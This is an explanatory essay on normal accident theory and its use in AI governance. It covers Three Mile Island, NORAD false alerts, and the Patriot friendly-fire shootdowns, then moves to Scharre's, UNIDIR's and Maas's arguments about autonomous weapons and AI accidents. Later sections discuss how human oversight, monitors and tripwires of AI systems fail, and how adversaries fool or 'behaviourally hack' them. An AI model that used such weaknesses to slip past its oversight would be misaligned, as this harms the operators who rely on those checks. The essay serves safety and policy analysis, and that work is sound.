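# Normal accident theory in AI governance research since 2016

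## What did Perrow and Sagan claim about accidents?

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have serious accidents even when capable people run them carefully. The sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on the safety record of US nuclear weapons. Researchers mostly applied it to reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and bombs until Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applied it to weapons that would choose their own targets. AI governance researchers then used Perrow's and Sagan's work to predict how AI systems would fail.

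In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explains that he calls an accident "normal" when it is an inescapable part of the system that produces it, even though it may be very rare. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies, so engineers add backups, buffers and alarms. A normal accident, or system accident, happens when two or more small failures combine in a way no designer foresaw, get past these safeguards and baffle the people in charge until it is too late.

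### Complexity and coupling

Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts can affect one another in unplanned and hidden ways. In a chemical plant, for example, engineers may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in either stage can spread to the other. Operators of such plants also have to infer much of what is happening from indirect readings. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. An assembly line is linear because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

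Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts, so a failure in one quickly affects the next. People cannot delay the process, its steps run in only one order, and the only spare capacity is what the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, improvise or find a substitute.

Perrow crossed the two properties to make a grid:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
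|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university produces many surprises, but somebody can nearly always cover for an absent teacher or reverse a dean's bad decision. Problems are both surprising and fast-moving only in the top right-hand cell, where Perrow put aircraft, space missions, chemical plants and military early warning alongside nuclear power. He placed systems on the grid by judgement, and their positions can change. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate, narrow lanes.

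### Three Mile Island

The accident began just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the plant's second reactor at 97 per cent of full power. A crew had been clearing clogged resin from a machine that purifies the water for the steam generators. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that work the machine's valves, as it had at least twice before, and the pumps that feed the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit. The plant at first responded as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds into the accident.

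Two faults then went unnoticed. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves on both of their lines kept water from reaching the steam generators. Investigators never settled why the valves were closed. Staff may not have reopened them after a test two days earlier, or someone may have closed them by mistake later. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Meanwhile, the relief valve, which should have closed after 13 seconds, stuck open and let cooling water drain out of the reactor.

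The instruments hid the second fault, the stuck relief valve, from the operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control-room light for the valve showed only that a signal to close had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also assumed that the reactor was full because the water level was high in the pressurizer, a tank connected to it. But the falling pressure was letting the reactor's water boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the core was being uncovered. High-pressure pumps had come on automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators, whose training had taught them to avoid filling the system completely, cut the flow to less than 100. The Commission concluded that if they had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with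 the relief valve stuck open.

The operators found the closed emergency valves after eight minutes, but they took two hours and 22 minutes to find the open relief valve. More than 100 alarms went off early on, the operators had no way to tell which ones mattered, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285 degrees Fahrenheit. An emergency procedure gave 200 degrees as the sign of an open valve, but the crew was used to a leaky valve and a hot pipe. At 6:22 a.m. someone shut a backup valve. Perrow credits a newcomer with the insight. One operator testified both that an incoming supervisor had suggested it and that the crew could think of nothing else to try. It took the operators almost another hour to turn the high-pressure pumps up again. Over half the core melted, but nearly all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the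 plant.

Perrow counts four failures in this sequence. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone.

### What counts as a normal accident

Most accidents are much simpler. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in an expected and understandable sequence, and better management or maintenance could have prevented it. Perrow put some of the most famous disasters of the 1980s in this class, including the gas leak at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant and the explosion at Chernobyl, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) said the same of Fukushima, whose operator had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Complexity and coupling had contributed to these disasters but had not caused them. In the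 same paper, he limited normal accidents to cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe and the failures cascade anyway.

Three Mile Island does not clearly pass that test. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also interfered with the high-pressure pumps. Davis-Besse was running at 9 per cent power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memorandum that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. An official at the nuclear regulator and an engineer at another utility raised much the same problem, but according to the Commission nobody passed the lesson on to the plants before the accident. Perrow thought the company had not tried very hard, but he argued that an accident would have happened eventually even if it had.

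Whether an accident was "unforeseen" depends on whose foresight counts. The control room crew at Three Mile Island had never encountered this combination of events, even in a simulator, but several engineers elsewhere had already described the central part of it in writing. A critic can therefore classify the accident on which Perrow founded his theory as a case of bad management, like Bhopal.

The theory is also vague about how often to expect a catastrophe. Perrow noted that hundreds of chemical plants had run for decades with the potential for a disaster like Bhopal, but only one such disaster had happened. A serious accident kills thousands only if the wind is unfavourable, a crowd is nearby and there is no warning. Many computers failed to handle the date change in 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow conceded in *Accidents, Normal* that the world was less tightly coupled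 than many had thought. By his account, the theory suits a single hard-wired system, such as a reactor or an aircraft, better than a set of loosely connected systems with many ways around a blockage.

### The dilemma of control

Perrow's most basic objection to the usual remedies was that they could not settle who should make decisions. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because responses must be immediate and only the top of the organisation can see the state of the whole system. But if the system is also complex, the first signs of trouble are small and strange, and only the people next to the equipment can make sense of them, so they need the authority to decide. A nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complex, so it needs central and local control at once. Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both, and found that most organisations running risky systems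 were too centralised. The only solution he saw was to redesign the technology to be simpler and less tightly coupled, even though this would make it less efficient. Where the possible harm was extreme and redesign would not work, he thought society should scale the technology back or give it up.

A group of researchers at Berkeley took a more hopeful view. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dates their work to the mid-1980s. They studied high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technologies with very few accidents. Aircraft carriers became the standard example. In a passage quoted by *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan summarised their view that a well-designed and well-managed organisation can compensate for human frailty and act more rationally than any individual in it. The leaders of such an organisation put safety first and say so constantly. The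 organisation keeps several independent channels for communication and decision-making, trains continuously, studies its near misses, and lets the people closest to a danger act on it. The Berkeley group's view also offers a reply to Perrow's dilemma, since a strong shared culture should allow leaders to leave urgent decisions to staff on the spot.

### Sagan's test

Sagan tested the two theories on the same evidence. In a 2004 review of *The Limits of Safety*, Purcell lists the main cases: the US nuclear alert during the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system at the North American air defence command (NORAD), and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. Sagan then used later events, such as the nuclear alert of 1973, to check whether the military had learned from earlier mistakes. The military was a favourable case for the optimists, because few organisations had more money,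 more discipline or a stronger reason to avoid an accident.

The false alert of 9 November 1979 shows how he argued. Technicians were testing new warning software with a simulated world war, on what the U.S. Space Force describes as an off-line backup system. The simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display and, at the same time, on screens at the bomber command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, which says that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received one call reporting some 250 Soviet missiles and a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm.

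Officers had begun to doubt the display within about a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that they had ruled the warning false in under six minutes; *November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force history note, gives eight. In a memorandum that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed to Brzezinski, Brown took "considerable reassurance" from the episode because separate warning paths had exposed the mistake, people had judged well, and the errors had gone no further. A high-reliability theorist would have agreed with this reasoning.

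Sagan called the false warning a normal accident and a symptom of deeper faults in the design of the command system. He argued that it ended safely partly because the night was quiet. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or the two countries had been in a crisis, more nervous officers might have launched bombers. Both readings fit the six minutes themselves, because nothing irreversible happened. The events that followed are better evidence, and most of them support Sagan's reading.

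Press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a staff member who had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the test software had reached the live display by a route that NORAD's commander later admitted his people could not reproduce. Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had ruled out a repeat. Within seven months NORAD's computers had produced three more false alerts. The Pentagon blamed those of 3 and 6 June 1980 on a 46-cent chip and a badly designed message format. Twos appeared where there should have been zeros, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD kept its fighters on the ground this time, so it had learned something. Still, Brown now warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day set off another alert, which is close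 to what Perrow would argue four years later.

Sagan argued that organisations learn little from such scares partly because of how officials interpret them. If nothing terrible happened, officials conclude that the safeguards work and come to think of the system as foolproof. If they must find a fault, it is convenient to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual, since they can replace either without changing the design or challenging its defenders. Sagan also added two causes that Perrow had underplayed, as *Accidents, Normal* acknowledges. People in complicated organisations can attend to only a fraction of what is going on, and groups within those organisations protect their own interests, so training suffers and investigators draw the wrong lessons. Perrow also noticed that investigators blame the conditions they find at the scene of an accident without visiting plants that had the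 same conditions and no accident.

Sagan wrote that the nuclear commands' problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety", and he did not think the commands were incompetent. The quotation comes from the closing passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016). He judged the high-reliability view weaker than normal accident theory. His evidence shows that near misses were more common, and learning poorer, than the high-reliability view implies. No catastrophe occurred, and his evidence cannot show that one was inevitable.

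### When safeguards cause accidents

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding redundancy, meaning duplicate parts and backups. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why redundancy can backfire, using guards at nuclear sites as his example.

The first is common-mode failure, where one cause disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. Suppose each safeguard fails one time in ten, so that three independent ones all fail together one time in a thousand. If a single cause also disables all three one time in a hundred, the rate of total failure rises to about eleven in a thousand, and a fourth safeguard vulnerable to the same cause lowers it only to about ten. Adding safeguards makes matters worse if each one also brings a new way for all of them to fail, as an extra guard might if he were working for thieves.

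The second reason is shirking, in which people take less care when they believe a colleague will catch the mistake. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel protected run the system harder and use up the margin the safeguard gave them. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security force, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted Sagan's central point that guards, unlike machine parts, affect one another's performance, and saw the same problem wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

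Perrow had already argued in *Normal Accidents* that added safeguards make a system more complex, which makes new kinds of accident possible. The alert of November 1979 supports both sides of the argument about safeguards. Independent satellites and radars showed that the reported attack was false, but the report had come from a test on a backup system.

### Four questions for any incident

Perrow and Sagan's argument comes down to four questions that an investigator can put to any incident, including one that involves AI:

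1. Did several failures interact, or did one failure do the damage?
2. Was the interaction unforeseen, and by whom?
3. Could the operators understand it in time?
4. Was there enough slack to stop it?

At Three Mile Island several failures interacted, the crew did not understand them for over two hours, and by then the core was badly damaged. Only the claim about the crew's understanding is open to dispute. In November 1979 the officers on duty worked out within minutes that the attack warning was false and had just enough time to act on that, so the incident counts as a near miss.

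## Why did researchers expect normal accidents from autonomous weapons?

Weapons that choose their own targets barely existed on 29 February 2016, when Scharre published his report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. No government had said it would build fully autonomous ones. Much of the debate about them concerned law and ethics, which Scharre left aside. He assumed that such a weapon would behave lawfully in most conditions, but concluded that when it failed, it could do far more harm than a similar weapon that needs a person's approval for every attack. He then used Perrow's theory to argue that testing and training could make such failures rarer but could never rule them out.

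### Control and damage

According to Scharre, a person can control an autonomous system by predicting where it will work and using it only there, or by stepping in when it goes wrong. How soon anyone can step in depends on the type of control. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it keeps going unless a supervisor halts it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can watch it or stop it until it has finished. These terms describe the supervision rather than the machine's intelligence, so even a household thermostat runs with the human out of the loop whenever its owner leaves the house.

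Scharre defines damage potential as the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. It depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the failure goes uncorrected. For a weapon, it also depends on the rate of fire, the ammunition on board and the range. He adds up the damage across every weapon of the same type, because a software fault in one is probably present in all of them.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a fault makes an air-defence weapon attack a wrong target every 30 seconds, and a supervisor needs five minutes to notice the problem, understand it and stop the weapon. Each weapon carries 16 missiles. Twenty weapons have the same fault and meet the conditions that trigger it at the same time.

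| Human control (invented example) | Wrong attacks per weapon | Wrong attacks by 20 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: the operator refuses approval after the first mistake | 1 | 20 |
| On the loop: the supervisor stops the weapon after five minutes | 10 | 200 |
| Out of the loop: the weapon fires until it is empty, after eight minutes | 16 | 320 |

Making the fault ten times rarer would make such days less frequent but would not change any figure in the table. Halving the supervisor's reaction time would cut 200 wrong attacks to 100. The shared fault is a common-mode failure, and Scharre thought human operators were much less prone to it. People also make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

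He compared two real weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has already chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, circles for more than two and a half hours looking for a radar to hit. If both had the same targeting fault, the Harpy would have far more time and territory in which to find a wrong target, and its operators might be unable to call it back. Each weapon can hit only one target, but a reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake.

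Operators could avoid all this if they knew in advance when a weapon would fail, but Scharre argued that complexity makes failures hard to predict. Ordinary commercial software has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has sometimes cut that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of these rates would leave 2,000 errors. Testers also miss interactions with the outside world. When eight F-22 fighters first flew across the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, can also make mistakes unlike those people make, which are harder to plan around. Researchers found that some of them identified what looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

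In Perrow's terms, these are sources of interactive complexity, and a weapon that fires without waiting for human approval is tightly coupled. Scharre saw a human in the loop as a way to restore slack, because one wrong attack would no longer lead automatically to another. His model was C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Its software marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, and an operator checks every target before the system fires.

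### Two shootdowns in Iraq

Scharre's main military evidence came from the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its radar tracks objects, its computers classify them, and the crew sees the results as icons on a screen. According to MIT Technology Review, the system also sends aircraft a coded challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and each interceptor missile steers by its own radar.

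The first was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* puts the shootdown at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, although Scharre dates it to the 24th. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operator, who had to approve the launch, accepted the classification and fired in self-defence. Both crew members died.

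British investigators found faults on both sides. According to extracts from their findings in an aviation forum thread, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the programmed description of an anti-radiation missile was based on the many types in use worldwide and was so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could match it. The investigators thought it should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly and engage early. On the British side, FlightGlobal (2004) reported a suspected power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which had looked normal to the aircrew. The Patriot battery had a crew, but investigators described it as operating in autonomous mode, meaning that it was working apart from other units without its usual communications equipment. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single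 cause was to blame.

The American findings focused more on habits that predated the war. An internal Army investigation, which Scharre quotes, criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". This is automation bias, operators' tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. In a briefing, the Army said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that IFF had also performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

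A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the radar, and nobody died. By then commanders were keeping the Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches.

On 2 April a Patriot crew's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference had probably produced the track, possibly because the Army had arranged its radars unusually. The operator brought the battery from standby to "ready" so that it could respond. But the battery was in an automatic firing mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so "ready" amounted to an order to fire. The Register (2004) reported that two Patriots hit an F/A-18C that Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. He died instantly. Army investigators could not establish why an interceptor launched at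 a false target had struck a real aircraft. White may have been close enough for the interceptor's own radar to lock on to his plane.

### How well the Patriot case fits

Several failures interacted in the first shootdown, and the crew had no time to discover their mistake. But most of this had been foreseen. Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and the trouble with IFF was well known. Scharre himself wrote that the IFF failure and the operator's uncritical trust were preventable, and blamed poor system design and training. Perrow later held that an accident is normal only if everyone tried very hard to be safe. By that standard, the Tornado's loss looks more like bad management than a normal accident.

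Scharre also counted the computer's classification, the IFF and the human operator as three independent safeguards that all failed. But the operator was hardly independent of the computer, since he was judging a threat that it had already labelled. The chance of all three failing therefore could not be calculated by multiplying their individual failure rates.

The second shootdown fits the theory better. Interference, a firing mode, an operator's routine action and the interceptor's own radar combined in a way that investigators could not fully explain. The standby rule, which commanders had introduced as a safeguard after the first accident, also contributed, because a crew preparing to defend itself now had to give a command that could release the missiles. Perrow had warned that safeguards could create new kinds of accident. Even so, Scharre allowed that better design or training might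 have helped the operator understand what "ready" would do.

Scharre concluded that the human crews had not prevented either shootdown but had limited their number, because they could stop and think after each one. He argued that a fully autonomous Patriot with the same faults might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft. This is a thought experiment, but the F-16 incident makes it plausible because it shows that the misidentification was not a freak event. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre adds that after the second shootdown, the US military effectively stopped using the Patriot for the rest of the invasion.

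Others drew different lessons from the same accidents. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board's task force found that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding traces the risk to choices that procurement officials and contractors made while developing the software.

### What an enemy adds

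Scharre thought normal accidents were more likely with autonomous weapons because enemies try to make them fail, whereas everyone who works in a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. Enemies can hack a weapon, feed it false signals, or learn how it behaves and provoke it into a mistake, which he called behavioural hacking. Rivals also keep their systems secret, so nobody can test in advance how their weapons will interact. He feared that these interactions could run out of control in a "flash war".

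An enemy also makes the usual estimates of risk unreliable. Suppose tests show that a weapon fails only when three unusual conditions coincide, which happens by chance once in a million uses. An opponent who discovers those conditions can create them for every weapon of that type on the same day. The failure rate from testing is then a poor estimate of the risk in war. Some of these failures are attacks rather than accidents in Perrow's sense, but they exploit the same hidden interactions that could have caused an accident.

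Rivalry also makes it harder to check what is happening. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had fooled the satellites. The Soviet government had a hotline to Washington, but a call would not have settled the matter, since the Americans would have denied a real attack as well. Nuclear plant operators may be unable to trust a gauge, but they don't have to allow for an adversary trying to deceive them.

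### Can a person act as the safeguard?

John Borrie, of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), had already spoken in October 2014 about catastrophic accidents and human control of weapons. UNIDIR developed the subject in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which is as pessimistic as Scharre about complex weapons but less confident in his remedy. Its main objection is that automation changes a person's job instead of simply making it easier. Pilots who supervise an autopilot can lose track of what it is doing, and then have only seconds to understand and solve a crisis. An operator meant to catch a weapon's mistakes is a form of redundancy, and can fail for the reasons Sagan gave, for instance by taking less care because the machine seems dependable.

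UNIDIR also doubted that armed forces would put safety first. Commanders may want radio silence to surprise the enemy, even though it stops anyone from monitoring the weapon. They may also not want their own weapons to be too predictable, because an enemy could exploit that. The institute extended the argument to machine learning, noting that nobody could formally prove how a trained network would behave. It called such systems tightly coupled, partly because a single network is opaque once trained, but opacity is a sign of complexity and does not show that the system lacks slack. UNIDIR thought that a human operator who could neither understand nor control a weapon might end up as little more than a scapegoat. One option it raised was a ban or moratorium under which anyone introducing autonomous weapons would first have to show that the weapons were safe.

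In 2017 Stephanie Carvin, a Canadian scholar of international security, used Perrow's term in the title of a paper on these weapons, *Normal Autonomous Accidents*. In 2018 Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, widened the subject from single weapons to military competition as a whole. In *Technology Roulette*, published by CNAS, he argued that superior weapons may deter attacks, but that the pursuit of technological superiority would make accidents more likely, because rivals copy new technology quickly, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, and the number of possible interactions grows.

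Danzig therefore put less emphasis on preventing every failure and more on surviving failures. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to build systems that can recover. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own technology through agreed reporting, shared controls and common contingency plans, because an accident in an opponent's laboratory or arsenal could harm Americans too. This goes further than Scharre's call for international rules on autonomy, since it means helping to make an opponent's weapons safer.

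Danzig judged that keeping humans in the loop was of "little and declining benefit", whereas Scharre had made it his chief safeguard. They differ over whether an operator will have enough time and information to do more than press a button. In the Patriot shootdowns, the operators had too little time and information to prevent the first mistake, but enough to prevent a series of them. Faster weapons make it harder to prevent a series too. By 2026 Scharre had moved closer to Danzig's view, writing in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* that people would be unable to supervise everything AI does in war and would have to trust it.

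### Is "inevitable" a prediction?

Scharre wrote that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems may be unlikely but become inevitable over a long enough period. If a weapon has a fixed chance *p* of a serious mistake each time it operates, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 63 per cent after 10,000 uses and over 99 per cent after 50,000. Scharre pointed out that a large campaign can involve millions of encounters with friendly forces, and therefore hundreds of mistakes, even with a weapon that passed 9,999 tests out of 10,000, which a policymaker might well approve.

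This formula does not include complexity or coupling. It gives the same result for a rifle with a worn safety catch, or for sentries who mistake a friend for an enemy once in 10,000 encounters. The conclusion follows if the chance is fixed and above zero, whether or not Perrow's theory is correct.

The chance of an accident per use may not stay fixed, however. Suppose that engineers learn from experience and halve it after every 10,000 uses. The expected number of accidents is then one in the first 10,000 uses, half of one in the next, a quarter in the next, and so on, for a total that never exceeds two. The chance of having no accidents never falls below about 14 per cent, however long the weapon remains in service, so an accident is still likely but no longer inevitable. Perrow's theory gives a reason to think that learning cannot continue like this, because hidden interactions keep turning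 up and new safeguards create more of them. In effect, the theory implies that the chance of an accident in such a system cannot be reduced below some level greater than zero.

Scharre's report contains evidence against a high minimum accident rate. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it set up the SUBSAFE programme, which checks the design, materials, construction and testing of each submarine. An admiral told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. At the old rate it would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, but it lost one, the uncertified *Scorpion*, in 1968. Scharre accepted this record but thought it impossible to enforce the same standards for autonomous weapons across many armed forces and countries. He may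 be right, but that is an argument that organisations able to enforce such standards are rare, and a high-reliability theorist could agree with it.

Perrow's theory also makes claims that go beyond the formula. Given equal care and equal use, complex and tightly coupled systems should have more accidents caused by interacting failures than simple or loosely coupled ones. Simplifying a system, or adding slack, should help more than adding another safeguard. It would count against the first claim if complex, tightly coupled weapons had no more such accidents than simpler ones over a similar number of uses, and against the second if extra safeguards kept reducing accidents without creating new ones. Leveson (2019) offers some support in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, where she credits the avoidance of needlessly complex software in critical nuclear command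 functions with helping to prevent a catastrophe. But there is no comparable American arsenal run with more complicated software to test this against.

Researchers have often applied the theory too loosely to test it. UNIDIR used Chernobyl to illustrate failures in complex, tightly coupled systems, and Scharre used Fukushima, although Perrow blamed both disasters mainly on avoidable mistakes. If any disaster in a complicated system confirms the theory, and a long safe period only means that the accident has not happened yet, no evidence can count against it. Perrow's handling of the year 2000 problem raises a similar difficulty. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he suggested that computer failures at the change of date might cascade into the quintessential normal accident. He lowered his estimate of how tightly coupled the world was only after the failures had stayed isolated.

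Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that Perrow used "normal" to describe how a system is built, not to forecast when it would fail. On this view, the theory helps people choose between designs. Governments can use it as Scharre did, to decide whether a weapon is worth having if some failures can't be prevented. Sagan's study of near misses had also shown that researchers can test the theory without waiting for a catastrophe.

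With this answer, the theory can still be used to compare systems, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular weapon is bound to have a catastrophic accident. Researchers would need to compare the accident rates of autonomous weapons with those of similar weapons that keep a human in the loop, and in 2016 no such record existed. The rates would also depend heavily on what researchers counted, as the Patriot's record shows. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Measured against the coalition's 41,000 flights, the same two shootdowns come to about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board's task force suggested an even larger base, since 60 Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

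## What makes an AI failure a "normal AI accident"?

By 2018 the argument had spread from weapons to AI in general. Maas (2018), a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, claimed in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* that even narrow AI systems, which do only one kind of task, are prone to the accidents Perrow had described. He worried that people would picture an AI accident as a factory robot injuring a worker or a chatbot malfunctioning, and would underestimate how often networked systems would fail and how far the damage would spread. He wrote that regulators should treat normal accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability".

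A normal AI accident is a normal accident in a system that relies on AI. The system includes the sensors, the software and the people who operate it, so an accident can begin with any of them. Maas accepted that AI is a very different technology from nuclear weapons, but he thought the two had similar operational weaknesses.

### Four premises

Maas started from the premise that AI systems are complex and opaque. He repeated Scharre's point about errors in ordinary software and UNIDIR's point that trained networks lack formal proofs, and he noted that testers cannot simulate every situation a network will encounter. After a failure, it may be unclear whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data, a hostile input or a virus. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from close calls, because operators may not recognize them. A system could therefore perform well for a long time and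 give little warning of how badly it might fail.

He also held that many AI systems are fast and tightly coupled, arguably more so than nuclear reactors. His examples were systems connected to large networks and systems that compete with one another in financial markets, cyberspace or on the battlefield. A supervisor with the authority to halt such a system may still be too slow. Like Perrow and Sagan, he expected some safeguards to backfire. Monitoring software, fail-safes and tripwires, which react when a system behaves suspiciously, can fail unnoticed or lead people to trust the system too much.

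The third premise is that the people who build and run AI want other things besides safety. A developer with a deadline may not report an odd result that looks trivial. A company may keep an incident secret because the details could reveal how its system works. Operators want to automate tasks for speed, but they also need enough separation between the parts to respond flexibly when something breaks. They also often trade safety for performance. One of his examples was software that tests computer networks for security weaknesses, which its makers may design to find unintuitive solutions and try them quickly.

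Competition, the fourth premise, makes all of this worse. Rivals have to act on messy and unreliable information, they push one another to react faster, and they try to hack or deceive one another's systems. Researchers had shown that an attacker could fool an image classifier without access to its training data or internal logic. Even developers who want to be careful may release relatively untested systems for fear of falling behind. Maas expected the problem to be worst in military AI, where speed is a great advantage.

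### Two exceptions

The paper describes two kinds of lower-risk setting. In the first, people carry out the machine's decisions slowly. Maas considered it a serious problem when courts use biased algorithms to help decide sentences, but officials still have to act on each result, which gives them time to notice mistakes or check the results for statistical bias. A human in the loop can therefore be a fairly effective safeguard.

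People do not always use the time they have to catch a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) cites an automated system in India that denied food rations to a person who later starved. Starvation is slow, so there was presumably time to reverse the decision. Slack prevents an accident only if someone is looking for the error and has the authority to correct it.

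The second exception covers sectors such as healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, where everyone involved wants the system to work safely. Maas thought this common interest could encourage rivals to share what they learn. But this common interest also exists at nuclear plants, which Perrow put among the systems most prone to normal accidents. If he was right, a common interest in safety may help people learn from accidents without removing the complexity and coupling that cause them.

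### Remedies

Maas wrote that there were no clear answers to the question of how to prevent normal accidents, and called his own proposals "largely speculative". He saw one advantage over nuclear power, which is that people can reconfigure AI more easily than a reactor. Regulators and developers could therefore look for ways to:

- reduce the coupling between an AI system and whatever it affects;
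- make the system less opaque, partly by funding research on explanations;
- limit its speed or autonomy when someone uses it outside the environment it was built for;
- encourage companies to use varied architectures, so that one fault does not affect every system at once;
- align organisations' goals with safety, and get them to share incident reports and good practice.

He appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act against a serious risk before they have proof of it. He also warned against relying only on a human in the loop. He thought the operator would at best become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when the machine fails, and at worst would introduce new errors.

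Some of these remedies work against each other. Varied architectures protect against common-mode failures, but they also increase the number of combinations to test. If ten companies run copies of one model, testers have to check how that model interacts with itself. If the companies run ten different models, testers also have to check 45 pairings of different models. Explanations could make a system easier to understand, but the software that produces them is another part that can fail. Slowing a system down adds slack, but a company or an army will resist this most where it faces the strongest competition, which is also where Maas expected the most danger.

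He asked for research on which sectors and uses have the properties that lead to normal accidents, and on designs in which either the machine or the operator could fail without both failing together. He left open whether future AI systems might become reliable monitors of other AI systems, but he ended by writing that the history of normal accidents suggests that "the error always gets through".

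### Five claims to test

The paper does not set out a list of predictions, but its argument contains five that investigators could check against real incidents:

1. **Cascades outrun operators.** Errors spread through AI systems faster than people can understand and stop them. To check this, an investigator would compare the time between the first error and the harm with the time the operators needed to respond.
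2. **Near misses go unrecognised.** Opaque systems give few warnings that people can interpret. The claim would look weaker if investigators kept finding that staff had noticed the same fault earlier and management had ignored them.
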